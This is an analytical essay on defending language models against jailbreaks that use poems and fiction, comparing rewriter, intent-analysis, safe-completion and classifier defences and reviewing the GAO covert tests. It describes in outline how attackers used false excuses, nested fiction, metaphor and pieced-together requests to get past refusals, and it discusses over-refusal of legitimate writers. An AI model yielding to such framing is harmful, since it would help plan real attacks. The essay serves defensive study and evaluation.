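Restatement helped least when the attacker could adapt. For two models it did slightly worse than no defence, but the differences were only five requests and two requests, so they may be due to chance. One plausible reason for the weak results is that a faithful paraphrase keeps a false excuse or a persuasive story, since these are part of the text's meaning.

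All the rates are probably too low, because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a GPT-4 judge scored the answer's harmfulness at 10 on a scale of 1 to 10.

A partial restatement may not be enough for verse. In one example from Sorokoletova and colleagues, Qwen3-14B kept giving a harmful answer as the researchers removed a poem's metrical devices, even when little more than a bare metaphor remained. It refused only after they removed nearly all the poetic devices. This is only one poem and one model, but a rewriter that removed the rhythm and kept the metaphor would not have prevented the harmful answer in this case.

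Rewriting the request first adds one more model call. The main model can't start until the rewriter has finished, so the user waits longer, by about the time it takes to write the request out again.

### What a real poem loses

A rewriter has to pick one reading of a metaphor, but a good metaphor is hard to paraphrase in full. Cavell ended his paraphrase of "Juliet is the sun" with "and so on". If a user sends the baker poem to get a recipe, replacing it with a plain summary loses little, except perhaps a reply in rhyme. But if the user wants a better last line, the summary leaves out the line they want improved.

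One repair is to use the restated version only to decide whether to answer, and then have the main model answer the original. This preserves the poem, but it can make a misreading by the rewriter more dangerous. Suppose the cake stands for a weapon and the rewriter takes it literally. If the main model sees only the restated question, it returns a cake recipe, which is useless to the attacker. But when the restated question is only a check, the request passes, and the main model may understand what the original poem is asking for. Using the restatement as a check therefore requires a rewriter about as good at metaphor as the main model, which is the parity condition that Wei and colleagues proposed for safeguards in general.

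Reading harm into a harmless request also hurts users under either arrangement. A rewriter might turn the gardener's war with the ivy into a question about weapons, and the gardener would be refused something they never asked for. The widow who writes about lying down in the snow beside her husband is a harder case, because "asks about dying of cold" and "asks for help with an elegy" are both defensible summaries of her poem.

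A service could show people the restated version and ask whether it is right. The gardener could then correct the mistake with one more message. An attacker could falsely confirm that they wanted a cake recipe, but they would receive only that recipe if the system answered only the version they had confirmed.

### Guessing the request from a draft answer

Wang and colleagues' own method starts at the other end:

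1. The main model drafts an answer. If the draft is a refusal, the system sends a standard refusal.
2. Another model, which can be smaller and cheaper, reads only the draft and guesses what request led to it. Its instructions say to choose the most harmful request if several would fit.
3. The main model responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original too. If it doesn't, the user gets the original draft.

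For the baker poem, the draft is a recipe, the guessed request is something like "Give me a recipe for a layered cake", and the main model does not refuse it. The user then receives the first draft unchanged, including its rhymes, which is an advantage over rewriting the request.

The other advantage is that the attacker writes the request but not the draft, so they have less control over what the guessing model reads. This probably explains why the method beat restatement in every row of the table. It did worst with Vicuna, which its developers had not trained particularly for safety. Step 3 works only if the main model refuses plainly worded harmful requests.

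A bad guess could cause a needless refusal, so the team added a test of whether the guess fits the draft:

fit = average log-probability of the draft's first N tokens, given the guessed request

If the fit between the guess and the draft is below a threshold, the system ignores the guess and sends the draft. This could let harmful responses to literary requests through. A recipe in rhyming couplets is a very unlikely response to a plain request for a recipe, so even a correct guess might score below the threshold, and the system would send the draft without checking it.

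The guess would also fail if the draft kept to the metaphor, just as such a draft gets past an output classifier that isn't given the request.

Wang and colleagues checked the effect on harmless use by having GPT-4 rate answers to 80 ordinary benchmark prompts, and they report little loss of quality. That is mildly reassuring, but they didn't test harmless requests that look harmful, such as the novelist's or the gardener's. The added computation is small, since the guess is short and the second answer can stop after the few tokens needed to recognise a refusal. The delay is more noticeable, because the system needs the draft before it can make the guess, so users can't watch the answer appear word by word.

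### Naming the purpose before answering

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, had the model identify a request's purpose before answering. The model first writes out the "essential intention" of the message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. It then answers using that statement and an instruction to follow safety policy strictly. Given the baker poem, it would write that the user wants instructions for a layered cake, and then provide those instructions.

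One of their attacks, DeepInception, nests a harmful request inside layers of fiction, so it is the most relevant to stories. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to that attack and the average time per test request in seconds. "Win rate" is the percentage of ordinary instructions for which a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. Each arrow goes from the result with no defence to the result with the two-stage method.

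| Model | Unsafe answers, nested fiction | Seconds per request | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 98.8 → 0 | 15.1 → 22.1 | 71.4 → 73.5 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 94.4 → 7.6 | 168 → 198 | 86.4 → 78.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.7 → 0 | 16.0 → 19.5 | 57.5 → 57.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.1 → 0 | 7.4 → 10.6 | 78.8 → 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8 → 0 | 6.1 → 8.3 | 80.3 → 76.6 |

The safety gains are large, but Zhang and colleagues labelled the answers to this attack by searching for stock refusal phrases, so a score of zero means that the model produced such a phrase every time. The harmless tests were general instructions, exam questions and a truthfulness quiz. None used stories in the same form as the attack, so the results don't show whether the models also refused harmless fiction.

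They conclude that the method doesn't significantly compromise helpfulness. That is generous, given that Llama 3's win rate fell by nine points and DeepSeek's by nearly eight. The drop could come from needless refusals or just duller answers, and the win rate doesn't show which.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's correct statements of purpose with a blank or random words on a set of role-play jailbreaks. Unsafe answers became more common as the share of wrong statements grew, but they stayed below 10% even when every statement was wrong, far below the rate without the defence. Understanding the request therefore accounts for only part of the effect, and the rest presumably comes from the extra turn and the instruction to be careful. For Llama 3, a simple safety reminder did about as well as the full method, with average attack success rates of 0.13% and 0.06% respectively. For Vicuna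 13B, the reminder did much worse, at 49.8% against 1.1%.

These models could usually work out what a request was for. On one jailbreak set, most of them could name more than 90% of the hidden aims when asked, but without the defence the weaker models gave safe answers only about 30% of the time. Even among models that recognised nearly all the hidden aims, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.3% to 19.3%. OpenAI's o1 models similarly answered a past-tense question after recognising that it might be harmful.

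Across the eight models in the study, the two stages increased the time per request by 18% to 70%. A version that combines both stages in one reply took no longer than using no defence. It worked almost as well as the two-stage version on Vicuna 13B, but on ChatGLM 6B, a weaker model, it reduced the rate of unsafe answers to one attack set only from 46% to 39%. These timings come from harmful requests, which a defended model mostly refuses in short replies, so a poet who gets a full answer would probably notice a larger delay.

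*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) moves the same idea into a filter in front of the main model. The filter votes several times on each request and gives a reason for each verdict. If neither side leads by at least two votes, it reconsiders the request along with the competing reasons. Its instructions are to judge the underlying aim, because harmless requests can also contain patterns typical of jailbreaks. This is the right instruction for poems, but a model may not be able to follow it. The voting needs at least two model calls for every request and more for ambiguous ones, which would tend to include literary requests.

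### Training a model to state the purpose

Developers can also train the model to do this step itself. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), a helper model writes a short passage of reasoning for each training example. The passage is written from the trained model's point of view and ends by stating the main intent of the instruction. The trained model then learns to write this kind of reasoning before it answers. If it received the baker poem, it would reason that the verses about flour lead up to a request for a method, state that the main intent is to get a cake recipe, and write the recipe. Answering this way needs no second model or extra call, only the time to write a few more sentences.

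For the jailbreak examples, the researchers told the helper which harmful request lay behind the disguise, so it only had to explain the connection. The trained model gets no such hint when it is in use. Like other safety training, this would need harmless examples, in this case poems whose stated purpose is that someone wants a poem. The researchers could get a stronger defence by attaching a special instruction only to the examples that taught intent, but this made the model much less useful.

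### Evidence about the user

All these designs concern content and likely use. To learn anything about a user's private aim, a system needs evidence from outside the request, and some kinds of evidence are easier to fake than others.

An attacker can give the same reason for a request as an honest novelist or security tester, as the false claims of permission in the Cisco Talos logs showed. A stated reason can still help a model choose between harmless readings, such as whether the user who sends the baker poem wants a recipe or a critique. Relying on it becomes risky when it leads the model to provide something it would otherwise withhold.

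Earlier messages are harder to fake because they have to fit together. The filter in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* reads the whole conversation because a harmful aim may emerge only gradually. But a user can start a new conversation, and repeated prompts in the WildChat log succeeded more often there. Account history covers earlier conversations too, and OpenAI already uses it for some cybersecurity requests. A determined person can open another account, though, and a new customer has no history.

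Verified professional access, in which a service checks someone's employer or licence before it relaxes a rule, is the hardest to fake. Passing the check is much stronger evidence of a legitimate aim than failing it is of a harmful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people with a legitimate need could pass, and 1% of those with a harmful aim could. Passing would cut the odds of a harmful aim by a factor of 40, but failing would raise them by a factor of only about 1.65, since most honest people would fail too. A licence also doesn't show what someone intends, so a licensed chemist with a grudge could still pass.

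### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested how far ordinary users could get in planning an attack with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), its staff randomly assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. The testers triggered safeguards on all four, such as refusals, deleted content or a suspended account. They got past these with common techniques, and within 12 hours each chatbot had produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

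*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, adds that the testers used personas designed to look like ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. Their prepared prompts failed on all four chatbots, but the testers succeeded by improvising follow-ups to the chatbots' answers.

GAO did not publish its techniques, so we can't tell how much of this depended on false reasons or whether any of it used fiction. The best evidence about false reasons comes from a letter Anthropic sent to GAO. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it does not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The company also said it could not verify GAO's findings.

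Investigators ran only one test per platform, as ABC News reported in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and did not disclose which company's product gave which result. If we treat the four tests as repeats of one experiment, four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of about one in two. The plans also had flaws. Mascaro mentions misplaced roads in one and, in another, high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO says in its summary that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The companies told GAO that they have since improved their safeguards.

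Even so, the order of events is a problem for any system that relies on what users say about themselves. The chatbots had already detected something wrong, but later messages got them to comply. A sensible rule would be to give very little weight to a new explanation after a refusal on a subject this dangerous. The same rule would be unfair to someone whose limerick the model had misunderstood, which is a reason to limit it to dangerous subjects.

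The likely use of an answer can also depend on the answers that came before it. By Brinsa's account, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the tests and found that three fell short of its current policy. A check that looked at one message at a time would have passed almost all of them, yet GAO judged that the conversation as a whole had produced a usable plan.

### Objections to profiling users

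The more a system relies on evidence about its users, the more data it has to collect and store about them. People tell chatbots about their grief, their sex lives and their politics, often in fiction or verse because they would not say these things directly. A record built to detect dangerous people would contain all of that, and writers who knew about it might avoid dark subjects.

Defenders of account checks can reply that companies already look for misuse after conversations end, so the question is how much they keep and for how long. A service could store a short-lived flag instead of the text, and limit the checks to the few subjects where one answer could kill many people. This would meet much of the objection if the list stayed short.

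Fairness is harder to fix, partly because false flags add up as someone sends more requests. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and makes its mistakes independently. Someone who sends ten harmless requests has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag, while a novelist who sends 1,000 has about a 63% chance. In practice the mistakes would cluster, because a crime writer returns to the same subjects, so the novelist could be flagged much more often than this estimate implies. A service that counts flags per account will therefore tend to suspect its most productive writers. It could instead measure the share of each account's requests that are flagged, which would correct for volume but not for subject.

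People may also never learn why a system deleted their work. Brinsa reports that two of the chatbots deleted parts of the testers' conversations the day after testing, and that GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. If federal investigators couldn't tell, a poet who loses a month of drafts has little chance of finding out. Notice and a way to appeal would help, but they would also give attackers some information about what the system detects.

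Verified access also disadvantages students, hobbyists, self-employed researchers, and anyone whose country or profession issues no document that the company recognises. Novelists, for example, have no licensing authority. The usual reply, that few of these people need the withheld material, is a good answer for novelists but not for an unaffiliated security researcher, who needs the technical detail and has no employer to vouch for them.

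## Can a system judge its answer instead of the request?

A system can judge its answer instead of the request when the danger lies in practical detail. It can write a poem or scene and leave out whatever would help someone commit a real crime, without knowing who is asking. OpenAI trained models to do this and found that they handled ambiguous requests more safely than models it had trained only to comply or refuse. Reviewers also found them more helpful.

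Judging the answer is harder when it continues the request's metaphor, or when someone collects harmless-looking pieces over many requests. Text that does harm without instructing anyone, such as a sexual story about a child, needs a different kind of rule.

### A scene in a clandestine laboratory

Suppose a thriller writer asks for a scene in which a chemist makes an illegal drug in a hidden laboratory. The system can't tell whether the book exists.

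The scene needs a person under pressure. The chemist might be a former teacher who has stopped answering her sister's calls. She works beside a window painted black and is hiding a burned hand from the man who pays her, because the last chemist who got hurt didn't come back. When a car slows down outside, she and the man stop talking. A reader can tell from this that the work is dangerous, that she is good at it and that she wants to get out.

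That passage includes no substance, quantity, temperature or sequence of steps, and adding them wouldn't improve it. Most readers couldn't tell whether a procedure was right, so they judge the chemist's skill by how she behaves, for instance by what she notices before her employer does.

One way to check a draft is to consider whether a page, taken out of the novel, would help someone in a real laboratory. If it would, it contains operational detail that should be removed. Everything else can stay, even if it is grim.

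The same scene about a frightened teacher can then go to both a novelist and someone who invented a novel to get a recipe. It gives the novelist a usable draft without giving the other person the recipe. Nobody has to decide which of them is lying, as every design that relied on the user's stated purpose required.

Some thriller writers want the technical passages to be accurate, and some of their readers enjoy checking. Both lose something when the model leaves out a working procedure, but much less than if it refused to write the whole scene. The model could instead make up a procedure that doesn't work, but leaving it out is safer. An invented procedure might accidentally come close to a real one or injure a reader who tried it, and only an expert could recognize the danger.

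### Safe completions

OpenAI calls this approach safe-completion training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain the need for it with two questions about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details. OpenAI's o3 model, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which was a little blunter.

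GPT-5, the first model to get the new training, withheld the figures even when answering the first version of the request. It pointed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

The training has two stages:

1. The model learns from example answers. As in the policy-based training described earlier, a reasoning model writes each example with the safety policy in front of it. It chooses one of three responses: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.
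2. The model then practises on safety-related prompts. Two scoring models read the prompt and the answer, and each gives a score from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness.

The reward for an answer is the product of the two scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The table applies the formula to the thriller writer, with invented scores:

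| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Scene without the procedure | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Scene with borderline detail | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Scene with a working procedure | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

An answer containing a working procedure receives no reward, however good the prose around it, and a bare refusal receives almost none. Under the older training, a refusal could be the ideal answer.

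The formula penalizes small violations less. If a borderline detail lowered the safety score from 1.0 to 0.95 but raised helpfulness from 0.9 to 1.0, the reward would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, and training would encourage the model to include the detail. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as helpfulness within strict safety limits, but whether the model learns strict limits depends on how severely the safety scorer marks down minor violations.

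OpenAI changed its policy on crime at the same time. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse requests that sought advice on wrongdoing or too closely resembled ones that did. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, if a user asks how thieves steal cars, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods.

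The request still matters in one situation, when a user states a clear intention to do harm. The model should then refuse even general information. That is reasonable, but fictional characters often announce such intentions, and a model that mistook a villain's threat for the user's own would refuse a scene it could have written safely.

### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too. The prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use, and a reasoning model graded four answers to each.

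In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on requests whose purpose was unclear. It barely changed safety on harmless and openly malicious requests, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about crime. GPT-5 scored nine percentage points higher than o3 on unclear requests and ten points higher on malicious ones.

Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing which model wrote them or what OpenAI's policy was:

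| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The human results are more persuasive evidence of helpfulness than the automated ones. On the automated four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety advice scores 2. Helpfulness scores on malicious requests rose by more than a point in the controlled pair, but part of that gain could come from refusals that added safety advice.

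GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less dangerous than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages don't show how often either model gave an unsafe answer.

OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own models and didn't break down the results by literary form. In the poetry study, GPT-5's rate of unsafe answers rose from about 1% in prose to 6% in verse, so the form of the request still matters even when training concentrates on the answer. A model has to detect that its draft is dangerous before it can leave anything out, and a poem may make that harder.

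### Classifiers that read the answer

Safe-completion training depends on the model that writes the answer, so if that model misunderstands something, there is no second check to catch the error. A separate classifier can provide that check.

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples it generated from a list of permitted and forbidden content. It called this list a constitution, but the list is separate from Claude's constitution, discussed below. In Anthropic's automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

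Anthropic also had people attack an earlier version of the system for an estimated 3,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. The 0.38-point figure comes from the later version, so the two results don't show that a single version was both that robust and that lenient.

The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* come much closer to measuring operational detail than the poetry study's rubric did. For each forbidden question, the grader has a list of topics that a full answer would cover. The grader checks how many of these an answer addresses, whether the answer uses terms correctly and whether it gives concrete steps. An answer that covers fewer than a set number of topics doesn't count as real help. On any such list, the scene with the painted window would score close to zero, while a cheerful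 poem containing a correct method would score high.

The 2026 successor uses the exchange classifier described earlier, which reads the answer together with the request. To reduce the compute required, Cunningham and colleagues arranged the checks in a cascade. A check that needs little compute looks at all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Some checks are probes on the model's own activations, which need very little extra compute because the model produces those activations anyway.

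Anthropic reported that the finished system refused 0.05% of production traffic and needed one-fortieth of the computing power of its baseline exchange classifier. That saving is relative to the baseline, so it isn't directly comparable with the 23.7% for the 2025 system. More than 1,700 hours of attacks by testers supported the claim that the finished system protects strongly against universal jailbreaks.

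These figures concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from them about fraud, harassment or suicide. They would not cover the thriller writer's drug laboratory scene unless the chemist were making a nerve agent.

That writer can't learn much from the 0.05% either, because it is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. The rate for scenes set in weapons laboratories could be far higher. Cunningham and colleagues suggest generating training examples that teach the classifier exactly where the boundary lies. For fiction, these could be pairs of laboratory scenes that are identical except that one contains a usable procedure.

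### Correcting an answer instead of blocking it

A classifier that blocks an answer throws away the whole scene because of one paragraph. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, rewrite the answer instead. The process has three steps:

1. The main model drafts an answer.
2. A component called a router reads the draft and labels it as harmless or as one of six kinds of harm: profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence, or harm in general.
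3. If the draft is harmless, the user gets it unchanged. Otherwise a corrector for that kind of harm writes a new version.

The router and the correctors are adapters, small sets of extra weights that the system switches on when needed. They reuse what the main model has already computed about the conversation, so a long conversation doesn't lengthen the wait before a correction begins. The company running the system needs access to the model's weights.

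On three safety datasets, the router scored above 80% on F1, a measure that combines the share of its harm labels that are correct with the share of harms it finds. The evidence for the corrections is weaker. Model judges compared each corrected answer with the original for the harm in question. The trained correctors, which were built on the Granite family of models, did about as well as ordinary Granite models that were just asked to make the correction. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on one harm may miss whether the new answer is still relevant to the prompt.

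This system would edit thrillers poorly, because they ordinarily contain violence and swearing. The team's definition of violence for its comparison models includes "describing physical harm". The system also handles only one harm per answer, so it might clean up the employer's language and leave a procedure in place.

The training data is another problem for writers. Each example pairs a harmful answer with a safe answer to the same prompt, but the safe answer is a separate reply rather than an edited version of the harmful one. In one pair, the harmful reply starts to explain how to manipulate someone, and the safe reply only offers to help with a psychology question. A corrector trained on such pairs learns to replace text. A novelist needs one that removes only the harmful sentences and marks what it removed, because the novelist could mistake an unmarked cut for a stylistic edit.

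*ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a more modest change. It keeps the model's decisions about what to refuse but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. A writer who was mistakenly refused still wouldn't get the scene, but the refusal would be less frustrating because the writer might learn that the procedure was the obstacle.

### Company rules on fiction

OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* has no general exemption for fiction. Its rule against facilitating crime is at the root level, so calling something a novel doesn't lift it. The rules on sensitive content are looser. The model shouldn't produce erotica or extreme gore by default, but artistic contexts are among the exceptions. In one example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the recommended reply is a story that is suggestive but not explicit, much like a safe completion.

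Under another rule, the model may translate, summarise or polish text that the user supplies, even if it contains material the model shouldn't write itself, because the user already has it. But the model shouldn't correct dangerous instructions or fill in their missing parts. If the thriller writer pasted in a draft that included a chemical procedure, the model could edit the dialogue but shouldn't correct the procedure.

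The same rule might allow some of the answers labelled unsafe in the tales study, if they only summarised the story.

OpenAI has revised the document more than once since then. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of October 29, 2026 organises its guidance around five values, including harm minimization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged from the previous text and the whole similar in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases, which include a good deal of fiction.

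Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good values over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be very serious or where the lack of a firm rule would invite manipulation. One of these rules forbids meaningful help with a biological weapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

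The constitution lists refusing to engage with fiction as a familiar failure of over-cautious models. When someone wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, it asks Claude to weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that the information will do harm. Askell and colleagues also write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", so simply refusing to write the laboratory scene would have a downside.

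Google's published rules are shorter. Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy lists what users may not do and allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. It doesn't explain how Gemini should write a difficult scene.

Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, the system would write the drug laboratory scene and leave out the method. The documents could differ on a detail useful to both the plot and a real criminal, such as how the police find the laboratory. OpenAI's policy on crime would allow a broad account of commonly known methods. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement of the particular conversation, which could suit an unusual novel better but is harder for a writer to predict. Attackers may also find it easier to argue with Claude's judgement than with a rule.

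### Disguised answers and harmless pieces

An answer can also be figurative, for example by using "sugar" throughout to mean something else. Reading the request alongside the answer helps only if the checker can interpret the metaphor.

A system could probably often recognize a harmful answer even when it is written as a metaphor. A model can hide a correct procedure in a metaphor only if it has worked out, in some form, what the metaphor stands for. A checker that sees the same conversation and is about as capable should be able to work it out too. The weak point is the lightweight first check in a cascade, which is less capable by design and decides what the more capable check sees. Probes might help because they read the activations of the model that interpreted the metaphor, but nobody knows how reliably harm in a poem shows up in those activations.

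Someone can also ask for harmful information in pieces that are harmless on their own. The thriller writer might request the scene, then a chapter in which the chemist trains an apprentice, then a glossary for curious readers. Each answer could add a little information, and a checker that judged each one separately might approve them all. The government's covert tests exposed this problem.

The natural reply is for the system to judge what the user would have after this answer, counting everything it has already told them. By that standard, it could still write the apprentice's chapter but would keep the specifics out of the glossary. This works within one conversation, and could work across an account with stored history, but not when someone spreads the pieces over several companies' models. In that case, each company can only respond by allowing less detail on the most dangerous subjects,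 which means withholding some harmless pieces.

### Fiction that harms without instructions

Some writing is harmful in itself, so asking what it would enable is the wrong test. A sexual story about a child contains no instructions, but it is harmful with or without the novel around it. OpenAI's rules treat creating child sexual abuse material as a red line, and they bar sexual content involving minors even when the user supplies the text. A fictional frame, a literary purpose or a claim that the character is older than she seems makes no difference.

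A ban on writing that sexualises children needn't block serious novels about abuse, though some people object that it will. Such a novel can show the fear beforehand and the damage afterwards without sexualising the child. The model still has to tell the two kinds of writing apart, and it may refuse a survivor's honest chapter by mistake. Producing sexualised writing about a child is so bad that a strict rule seems right here, even with some mistaken refusals.

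Writing about real people is harder to judge from the answer alone, because the answer may not reveal the harm. A comic story about a clumsy, friendless boy called Daniel is harmless if Daniel is invented, but if he is in the user's class, the user may intend the whole class to read it. In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, the model declines to help a user taunt a schoolmate for being gay but roasts a balding professor who asks for it. Both requests call for insults, but they differ in who the target is and whether he agreed. A system can learn that only from the conversation, so it still needs to understand the request.

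Persuasive text has a similar problem. Suppose the thriller needs a speech by an extremist recruiter. The Spec forbids content that promotes violent extremism and allows critical or factual discussion in contexts such as news, history and education. Fiction isn't on that list, though the list is only illustrative. An effective speech would work just as well on a recruitment website. The writer could instead show only fragments of the speech and have the narrator watch a lonely boy in the front row start to nod. The reader would then see that the speech works, but the text wouldn't contain a complete speech for a recruiter to reuse.

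The literary encouragement alleged in the Gordon lawsuit would also pass a test for operational detail.

A system can still judge its answers in these cases. Yuan and colleagues gave each category of harm its own policy, including separate ones for erotic content and hate, so their safety scorer can mark a story as harmful in itself. But comparing useful and useless detail, which works well for the laboratory, doesn't help in judging such a story.

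### Who can judge how dangerous an answer is?

It takes expertise to know whether a technical passage would help anyone. Yuan and colleagues chose human reviewers with a good record on office work and asked them to rely on their own sense of what was safe. Such reviewers can see that an answer looks technical, but not whether it contains the fact an attacker was missing. Even experts disagree, as the three in Golchin and Wetter's study did about whether answers would be practical in the real world.

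A list of topics like Anthropic's makes the task easier, because a knowledgeable person can write it once and a model can then compare thousands of answers with it. But the instructions give credit for relevant keywords, so a novel full of accurate jargon could look more useful than it is. A new method that isn't on the list could also look harmless, and this matters more as models start to find things experts haven't.

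For a few subjects, a system can withhold certain types of detail, such as amounts, conditions and the order of steps, without judging whether they are correct. Even a reviewer who knows no chemistry can recognise these details. Withholding them hardly affects the thriller writer, whose scene doesn't need them, but it is a much bigger problem for a toxicologist or chemistry student who asked specifically to get them.
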